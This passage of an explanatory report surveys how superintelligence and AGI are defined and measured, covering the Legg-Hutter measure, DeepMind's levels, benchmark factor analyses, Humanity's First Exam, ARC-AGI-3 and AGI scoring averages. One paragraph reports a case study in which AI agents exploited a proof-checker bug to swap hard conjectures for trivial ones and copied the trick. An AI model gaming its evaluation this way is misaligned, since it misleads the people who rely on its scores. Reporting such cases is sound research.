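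Nobody can calculate the exact score. To find K(μ), one would have to check every shorter program to confirm that none describes the environment. Some of these programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer to the true value the longer it runs but never finishes. They propose an approximation as the basis for a practical test.

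The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Real situations need not be simple, and a doctor who picks the simplest explanation of an incomplete medical record may choose the wrong treatment.

An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language used to write its shortest program. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages, which should be small for any reasonable language. But each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so even a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million, which might be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

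### An AI that equals the best living expert in every field

Imagine an AI that is exactly as good as the best living person in every field. It equals the leading organic chemist at organic chemistry, the finest novelist at writing novels and the most skilful negotiator at negotiation. It works at human speed, and only one copy is running. No person has ever had anything like that range. The definitions disagree about whether it is superintelligent:

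| Definition | Does the AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | It equals the cleverest people but does not far surpass them |
| Bostrom's 1998 definition | No | In each field, the best human brain is as good |
| Bostrom's 2014 definition | Depends on the reading | Yes if "humans" means typical adults, no if it means the best |
| Speed superintelligence | No | It works at human speed |
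| Collective superintelligence | No | One copy cannot vastly outperform every existing organisation |
| Quality superintelligence | No | In each field, somebody already thinks as well |
| Strong superintelligence | No | It is far below humanity's combined ability |
| DeepMind's AGI | Yes | It is well above the median person |
| DeepMind's ASI | No | Tens of thousands of experts would beat it on many problems |
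| Human obsolescence | No | It would do better with other experts' help |
| Dominating every all-human firm | Yes, if ties count | No firm's average employee is better at anything |
| Legg-Hutter measure | No verdict | It would score highly, but the measure has no line |

Genewein and colleagues write that an AI at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, "would arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence". It would fall between their AGI and their ASI, a level they don't name because they don't need finer distinctions for their report. They concede a good deal here to people who think that superintelligence begins at the top of the human range. But a model that matches the top scorers on written tests and does worse than a competent adult at other work still doesn't qualify, because it doesn't equal experts across a broad set of tasks.

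The imagined AI could also move up the table without becoming any smarter. If its developer ran 20,000 copies at ten times human speed, they would do 200,000 years of expert work in one year, as much as the DeepMind group does in ten years. Every copy would know every field, and none would be limited to the technology of 2010. If they coordinated well, they might clear the bar on many problems. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and think the main question is which kinds of task such groups can handle.

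Copies of an AI help most with problems that split into parts. They may also share the same blind spots, whereas 20,000 people bring different training and hunches. Even so, computing power and good management may account for much of the gap between equalling every expert and outperforming whole organisations, so a developer with enough chips might close it quickly.

### Whether a bar this high would come too late

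One practical objection to the DeepMind definition is that if governments waited for proof that a system outperforms entire research fields at virtually everything, they would probably get it long after the system had begun to change the world.

Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They ask whether people would recognise an ASI if given one, and answer, "Certainly not if we only gave it mundane tasks." They also admit their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks". Testing a machine on a single problem would require employing the 20,000 experts for ten years, which would cost $20 billion at $100,000 a year each. The experts would also have to forget everything invented since 2010.

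There is no need to hire the group if a machine solves in weeks a problem that thousands of specialists have failed to solve for decades. But this evidence works best where people can easily recognise a solution, as in mathematics, whereas the definition covers virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues also cite a test suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. Success would be easy to recognise, but Einstein did most of that work himself, so a machine could pass and still be far below the level of 20,000 experts.

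The authors suggest ways to measure ability without a human yardstick, such as contests between AIs, which is how people already rate chess engines. Contests can rank machines far above the human level, but the winner's rank doesn't tell us how it compares with a research field. Automatic scoring has its own weakness, because capable systems find ways to cheat. In one case study that the authors describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. (Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.)

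The objection is sound if the bar is meant as an alarm, but much weaker if it only defines the word. Meteorologists define a hurricane by its wind speed and still issue warnings before the wind reaches that speed. People who worry about superintelligence can likewise watch for earlier signs. Bostrom's curve includes one, the "crossover", after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than others do. A developer could look for the crossover in its own research records, without testing the system against 20,000 experts.

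A legal ban that applied only to systems above DeepMind's high bar would probably take effect too late to prevent anything. The bill from Sanders and Casar avoids this problem with a much lower bar, but it covers many systems that few researchers would call superintelligent.

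## The case that intelligence is not one scale with a line to cross

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence has far too many dimensions for one number to summarise it fairly. They therefore reject the single scale assumed both by people who draw the line for superintelligence just above the smartest person and by those who draw it far above a whole research field. If they are right, an AI could outscore every genius on a test and we still couldn't say how far it had moved toward superintelligence, because there would be no single distance to measure.

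### Why any single scale is arbitrary

To build a scale of general intelligence, somebody would have to list the kinds of mental task, decide how much weight to give each, measure how well a system does at each, and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no set of weights is the right one, because for any plausible set there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

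Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 at mathematics and 90 at managing long projects, while a model scores 95 and 50. If the two tasks count equally, the person wins by 75 to 72.5. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, the model wins by 77 to 72. Further testing can't settle which weighting is correct, since people who choose different weights may agree on every score. (The Legg-Hutter measure sets its weights by a formula, but somebody still had to choose the formula.)

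Most writers avoid the problem by using people as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the human standard is hard to justify and that it shifts, since people treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and nobody defines general intelligence by what apes can do. Humans have a very small working memory, read slowly and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

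People care more about medicine, science and running companies than about echolocation, so a standard of intelligence based on human concerns is useful to them even if it wouldn't suit dolphins. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for this by referring to domains "of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel could also accept such a standard, because they say that general intelligence is always relative to a chosen set of goals and environments. But agreeing on which tasks matter doesn't settle how much weight to give each one.

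Bostrom's definition also depends less on weights than it seems to. A model that scored 95 at both mathematics and long projects would beat the person in the example under any weighting. A system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains is close to that case, so we could recognise it without a scale. The weights matter earlier, while a system is far ahead in some domains and behind in others. Calling such a system "80% of the way" to superintelligence has no definite meaning until somebody picks the weights.

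Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They expect people to keep some advantages over AI as long as its design differs from the brain's. This forecast about machines may prove true, but it doesn't follow from the point about weights.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish "familiar" from "strange" intelligence instead of ranking intelligences. The more an intelligence resembles ours, in what it does or how it does it, the more familiar it is. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, though even an octopus has a body, finds food and looks for mates. AI shares neither our evolutionary history nor our bodily needs, so they call it the strangest intelligence people have met. They expect it to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the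 same subject.

A high IQ score does not show that an AI has broad ability. People who are good at solving puzzles may also have a wider set of abilities, but we can't assume the same of a machine that solves puzzles in some other way.

By the same reasoning, a silly error does not show that an AI lacks broad ability. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition system give it an absurd label, and critics have long cited such errors as evidence that these systems understand nothing. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the systems were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Humans have blind spots too, since optical illusions fool nearly everyone, but nobody takes these as evidence against human intelligence.

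This rules out relying on a single impressive score, as enthusiasts often do, or a single embarrassing mistake, as sceptics often do. Errors still matter, because a system that failed at a wide range of tasks would have less general intelligence by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition. Weakness at even one task also matters a great deal to someone who relies on the system for it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her forthcoming paper "The Global Brain Argument" introduces "savant systems", which are far better than people in some areas and far worse in others, like the rare people who can name the weekday of any date but need help with daily life. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the term "savant". Schneider counts today's chatbots as savant systems. To match a normal adult exactly, a chatbot would have to improve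 at its weak tasks and get worse at its strong ones, which no developer would want. She therefore warns against waiting for an AI that acts just like us as a sign that superintelligence is near.

A related argument has circulated since 2023 among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Almost everyone agrees, if asked, that AI has no IQ. Yet researchers draw charts with a "capability" axis that has no unit, and talk about dog-level or human-level AI as if a machine would pass each level in turn. Machines mastered chess before they could write fluent essays, and when they could write fluent essays they still failed to count the letters in a word. According to this argument, if AI had anything like an IQ, developers could have used it to predict what the next model would be able to do, but new abilities kept surprising them. Anyone who plans to act when AI reaches a certain level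 may never get a clear signal.

### What a general factor is

This last argument includes a claim that we can check, namely that there are no reliable correlations between AI's skills. In people there are. The correlations below are invented, but they are typical of what psychologists find when many people take the same four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
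| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Puzzles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Memory | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other. Every correlation in the table is positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. The general factor is the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Its strength is the share of those differences (the "variance") that it captures.

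When all the correlations are equal, the share is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*,

where *k* is the number of tests and *r* is the correlation between them. The correlations in the table average 0.4, so the share is about (1 + 3 × 0.4) / 4, or 55%. With four unrelated tests it would be 25%, no more than a single test captures by itself. With four perfectly correlated tests it would be 100%. The usual share for people is 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

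### Factor analyses of AI benchmarks

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, ran the same analysis with AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores for 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, mainly because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting the older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond).

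Among these 19 models, one factor captured 90% of the variance. This is partly because later models do better at everything, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary in children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's score with the one predicted from its release date. All ten correlations were still positive, from 0.47 between school arithmetic and PhD-level science to 0.90 between school arithmetic and programming. They averaged 0.71, and the factor's share fell to 77%. He also cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found a share of about 66% in a sample of 591 models.

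The claim that AI's skills don't correlate is therefore wrong for language models, whose general factor looks at least as strong as the human one. This strong factor also makes the choice of weights less important when comparing these models. If every pair of the five benchmarks correlated at 0.71, an index of any two would correlate at about 0.85 with an index of the other three, so people who disagreed completely about which benchmarks matter would still rank the models in much the same order.

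Krakauer's title refers to a rise and fall, which he found by analysing each period separately. These are the results for the core benchmarks without GPQA Diamond, which did not exist in the earliest period:

| Period | Models | Share captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
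| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that the factor was strongest when every developer used the same method, training larger models on more data, and that it weakened as they began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before answering.

The samples are too small to establish this. Krakauer accepts that no statistical test is possible with four models, and his own check on chance results shows that the 64% is weak evidence. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, which destroys any real relationship, the first factor still captured 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often.

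The fall from 92% to 80% rests on somewhat more data, and Krakauer found a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, when he included the science benchmark. But benchmarks' ceilings could explain part of the fall. Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other benchmarks. The analysis also includes no models from 2026.

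Even a strong and stable general factor in models' test scores would not show that models have one underlying ability. Rich towns tend to have better roads and better libraries because money pays for both, and a large computing budget may similarly improve a model's arithmetic and its science by separate routes. Krakauer makes the same distinction for people, between *g* as a statistical summary and *g* as a cause.

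A factor found among language models shows which models are better than others, but it would not place them on a scale with people. If Krakauer had added chess engines and self-driving cars to his sample, the correlations would probably have collapsed, and people may differ from language models in equally important ways.

Finally, a factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all the models share, because it uses only the differences between them. If every model failed every question about what is happening in a picture, those questions would not affect the result. To find such weaknesses, researchers have to look for tasks that people find easy and compare the models' answers with people's.

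### Easy questions that models get wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google looked for such tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote 321 new questions of the same kinds. At least one of five leading models from spring 2026 had failed each question in four tries. Four people attempted nearly all of the questions without tools, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of them solved. They also removed ambiguous questions, which left 136, and added three close variants of each, for a total of 544. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

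Eighteen models then tried every question six times. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and nearly every model could solve at least one question in every group of four variants. The authors were more interested in consistency, so they also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. If a model got a question right *c* times out of 6, the chance that 4 of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

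C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 things from *n*. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the score for the group. Suppose a model is right every time on three variants and slips once in six tries on the fourth. It was right on 23 of 24 tries, or 96%, but its consistency score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%. On this stricter measure the best five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

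About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to prevent them, because a model that has misread a picture can keep reasoning from the same mistake. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on visual tasks only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

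People did best on visual questions (84% right) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%), while the models scored 83% on the visual questions and 98% on the others. Across 19 kinds of question, the order of difficulty for people correlated at −0.64 with the order for models, so the kinds that people found harder tended to be easier for models. Logical deduction gave people the most trouble and models hardly any. The figures for people and models come from somewhat different sets of questions, all chosen because models had failed them, so the exact correlation could change. Still, this is the most direct evidence yet that AI's intelligence is strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense.

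The 86% measures the best models' consistency on known blind spots, not their accuracy on everyday questions. Nobody asked people for 16 right answers in a row. On the final 136 questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time on a single try, which is worse than any of the best five models. If a person with that accuracy made slips at random, their chance of 16 right answers in a row would be only about 21%. Real slips are not purely random, so the true figure is probably higher, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure it. The exam is much better evidence that models make different mistakes from people than that they make more mistakes.

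A single model's scores can still differ sharply between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Its consistency score on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam was 73.9%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that its designers made as unfamiliar as possible. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can use at most a few keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has at least six levels that build on each other. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so acting at random earns very little.

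*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that every game was solved by at least one person in testing, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. A typical person may not solve all the games. On the foundation's previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, the average person scored 66%, although any group of five to ten people could together answer every question, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*.

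The gap between people and AI on ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, where it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games.

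In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this result also required the adapted setup. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on that setup, at 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

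The two setups differ in what the model retains. On the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so that they still fit. GPT-6 Astra on low reasoning effort scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one.

It is debatable which setup gives the fairer comparison. Human players kept their ordinary memory between moves, which is a reason to prefer the adapted setup. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should also succeed on the standard setup, which treats every developer's model alike. The difference complicates placing models on a single scale of intelligence, because the same model can appear far below the human level or above it depending on the software around it.

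In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the September result "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI.

Marcus writes that the key question is how robust the model's ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows this yet. He expects many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks.

### Whether the gaps are closing or moving

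Individual gaps have closed quickly. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a year later, the winner of ARC Prize's own competition scored 91.25% on the same benchmark, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. On the visual part of Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's consistency score also rose, from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than three months later.

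Researchers keep finding new gaps partly because they look for them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", and the foundation designs each new benchmark around what models still can't do. Models will always score low on such a benchmark at first, so a low score at launch is poor evidence that AI in general is far behind.

Designers of abstract puzzles now need much longer and harder tasks to separate people from models. People need about 30 seconds for a task in the first ARC-AGI benchmark, about 300 seconds for one in the second, and up to 20 minutes for a game in the third. For the next generation, the foundation behind the benchmarks is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, which most people couldn't complete in an afternoon. In vision, Kelly and colleagues could still find many tasks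 that separate people from models and take people only about a minute.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that closing gaps one at a time will solve the underlying problem. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, published in June 2026, she argues that in people, having one skill often predicts having similar ones, but that this is not true of AI. She cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Models that had solved the original problems did much worse on the altered ones. She attributes such failures to language models learning by predicting text, whereas people explore the world with bodies, motives and curiosity. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she calls AI an "alien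 intelligence" and wants researchers to study it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

Krakauer's and Mitchell's claims are about different things, though they seem to conflict. Krakauer compared models by their benchmark scores, each an average over hundreds of questions, and found that models that do well on one benchmark do well on others. Mitchell is describing what happens within one model when somebody slightly changes a question.

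On that smaller scale, Humanity's First Exam gives Mitchell some support. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group of four near-identical questions, it usually failed only one of them, and failing one variant only weakly predicted whether it would fail another. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, yet the models made hardly any mistakes on the other three. Such failures have become rarer since the studies she cites, but a user still can't tell from a high average which question a model will fail next.

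## Where the line for general intelligence has been drawn

The dispute over whether high test scores make an AI superintelligent repeats an older one about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several times since 1950, people have named an achievement that would show that a machine had human-like intelligence. When a machine managed it, many of them concluded that the achievement did not require such intelligence. Researchers have since proposed thresholds that cover the whole range of human thought, but they still disagree about whether current models have crossed them.

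### Chess, conversation and exams

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it was good only at chess. Before then, a machine that could do this had seemed likely to have general abilities in planning, memory and judgement, because good chess players need them.

The Turing test covers much more, because a conversation can turn to any subject. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes a March 2025 study there in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognised the actual humans.

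This result casts doubt on the test. A perfect imitation of a person would only do as well as real people, so the judges must have relied partly on signs that have little to do with thinking. Much cruder programs had fooled judges before. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that exploited superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, conclude that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

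A model can pass professional exams and still lack basic abilities. These exams seemed a safer threshold than conversation because passing them takes more than fluency, but Columbia Engineering's *What's AGI and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical* points out that GPT-4 could pass a range of standardized tests and still fail to tell when the third letter of a word was "k". Tech Policy Press's *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* argues that a model that passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knows the law, and doesn't even behave as if it can do other parts of legal practice, such as valuing the truth. Bar examiners can leave many abilities untested, such as remembering next week what a client said today, because nearly everyone who takes the exam has them.

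People who are impressed by AI accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by demanding a harder test whenever a machine passes one, so that no machine can ever succeed. The consultancy Forrester's report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this charge against Gary Marcus, who helped write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten achievements he had named for a bet. Forrester thinks several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI.

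Sceptics reply that each success showed what the test had failed to measure. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence. As Krakauer summarises the argument, a developer can make a system skilled with enough training data, whether or not it can reason about anything new.

The reply is clearly right about chess. But it becomes an excuse if critics can use it after any success, and the best way to prevent that is to name the tasks in advance. Marcus named five in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues think failure at some of these could show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that success at all five would show that it is.

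Definitions of general intelligence can also become less demanding. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant flexible, robust competence in new situations, and that others later weakened it to mean good benchmark results or economically useful work. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which Morris and colleagues identify as the first use of the term, already required systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

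### The *Levels of AGI* table

Morris and colleagues, all of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the single line with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, meaning whether it reaches that standard on one clearly defined set of tasks or on a wide range of them. These are their levels, with the examples they gave in 2023:

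| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
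| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (artificial superintelligence) |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. From level 2 up, that group includes only adults who have the skill in question, so a machine's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach it on *most* cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so "Levels of AGI" classed them as Emerging AGI.

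An IQ of 135 is at about the 99th percentile of the general population, so a model that scores 145 on visual puzzles easily has a Virtuoso's rank among ordinary adults. Because the score covers only visual puzzles, the model belongs in the grid's narrow column, with Deep Blue. To reach the general column, it would need similar results on most other kinds of mental task.

*Levels of AGI* doesn't specify what share of tasks a system must perform to count as general, but expects it to be "very high" and short of 100%. It lists properties that a benchmark should have without building one, including that testers should keep adding tasks. A system fails if testers can find things that people can typically do and it can't, and passes once the remaining failures are too specialised or odd to matter in practice. The paper also has no steps between narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents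 for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines several levels of generality for AI agents.

The Competent level is also harder to reach than it sounds. If the tasks include professional ones, a Competent AGI has to be about as good as the average programmer, translator and accountant, and hardly anyone is that good at all three jobs. A test of "average" performance can therefore exclude every human if it uses a different comparison group for each task.

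### A score for matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned this into a number using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and these into narrower ones, such as recognising objects in pictures. Publishers have based nearly all the main clinical IQ tests on it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests of them for machines, and made each worth 10% of the total. A system that gets full marks on all ten scores 100% and counts as an AGI.

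| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

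GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A person with that profile could pass a calculus exam but could not learn a new colleague's name. Both models got all four of their retrieval points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none for avoiding made-up facts.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released much stronger models. GPT-5 scored zero on one part of reasoning, working out an unstated rule from feedback alone. Models now solve games on ARC-AGI-3 that require much the same skill, so a new assessment would probably give a higher total. Nobody has published one, and it's hard to guess how many points the newest models would get for long-term memory.

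Even an up-to-date score could not show superintelligence, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. That limit makes sense for a definition of AGI, but it means a model better than every living mathematician would earn ten points for mathematics, the same as GPT-5.

### How to average an uneven profile

The total of 57% is a plain average, in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Imagine a model that scores 95 out of 100 on eight abilities and 10 on the other two. There are three common ways to average its scores:

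- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten: (8 × 95 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 78.
- The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root: (95⁸ × 10²)^(1/10) ≈ 61.
- The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of their reciprocals: 10 / (8/95 + 2/10) ≈ 35.

A model that scored 78 on everything would get 78 from all three methods. The geometric and harmonic means are lower for the uneven model because they penalise low scores more heavily. They also give its developer a different idea of what to improve:

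| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 95, two at 10 | 78 | 61 | 35 |
| Eight at 100, two at 10 | 82 | 63 | 36 |
| Eight at 95, two at 30 | 82 | 75 | 66 |

Perfecting the strong abilities raises the arithmetic mean by four points, as does making modest progress on the weak ones. But the modest progress nearly doubles the harmonic mean, while perfecting the strong abilities barely raises it.

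Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean flatters current models, because mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs memory that lasts. All three means belong to one family,

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where the *s*'s are the scores, *n* is how many there are, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. The formula breaks down at exactly 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati doesn't choose one value. The coherence-based measure is the average height of the curve M(*p*) as *p* runs from −1 to 1, which for the imaginary model is about 59.

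On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5, one point higher than the final figure.)

Much of GPT-5's fall comes from its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however good the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on that number. Counting the zero as 1% instead would raise GPT-5's coherence score from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30%. By the same formula, its coherence score would be about 55%, though its plain average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's.

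Fourati supports the 24% figure for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities, which could easily be close by chance.

The better argument for a strict average is that many jobs need several abilities at once. A doctor who reasons brilliantly but can't remember patients is a poor doctor. But a strict average can penalize a missing ability too heavily when something else can make up for it, as written notes partly can for memory. No single value of *p* will suit every kind of work.

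The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because each ability is capped at 100 and any of these averages reaches 100 only if all ten abilities do. But it can change how close a system appears to be, so the claim that GPT-5 was "more than halfway to AGI" is true on one average and false on another.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Some people think no such score is needed because AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were AGIs because they could discuss almost any subject in many languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but replied that a model also has to be reliably right.

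Four researchers at the University of California San Diego made a stronger case in *Nature* in early 2026. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reasoned from how we judge people. We credit other people with general intelligence because they perform well in many domains, without looking inside their heads. No individual is perfect, masters every subject or makes revolutionary discoveries on demand, so it would be unfair to require these things of a machine. Chen's conclusion, as Johnson quotes it, is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

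They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as winning Olympiad gold medals, solving PhD-level problems in several fields and reasoning competently about practical matters. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third is a standard for superhuman intelligence that few people would meet.

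They also answer several common objections:

- *Models make things up.* People have false memories and cognitive biases, and we still count them as intelligent.
- *Models have no body.* The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not reduce his intelligence.
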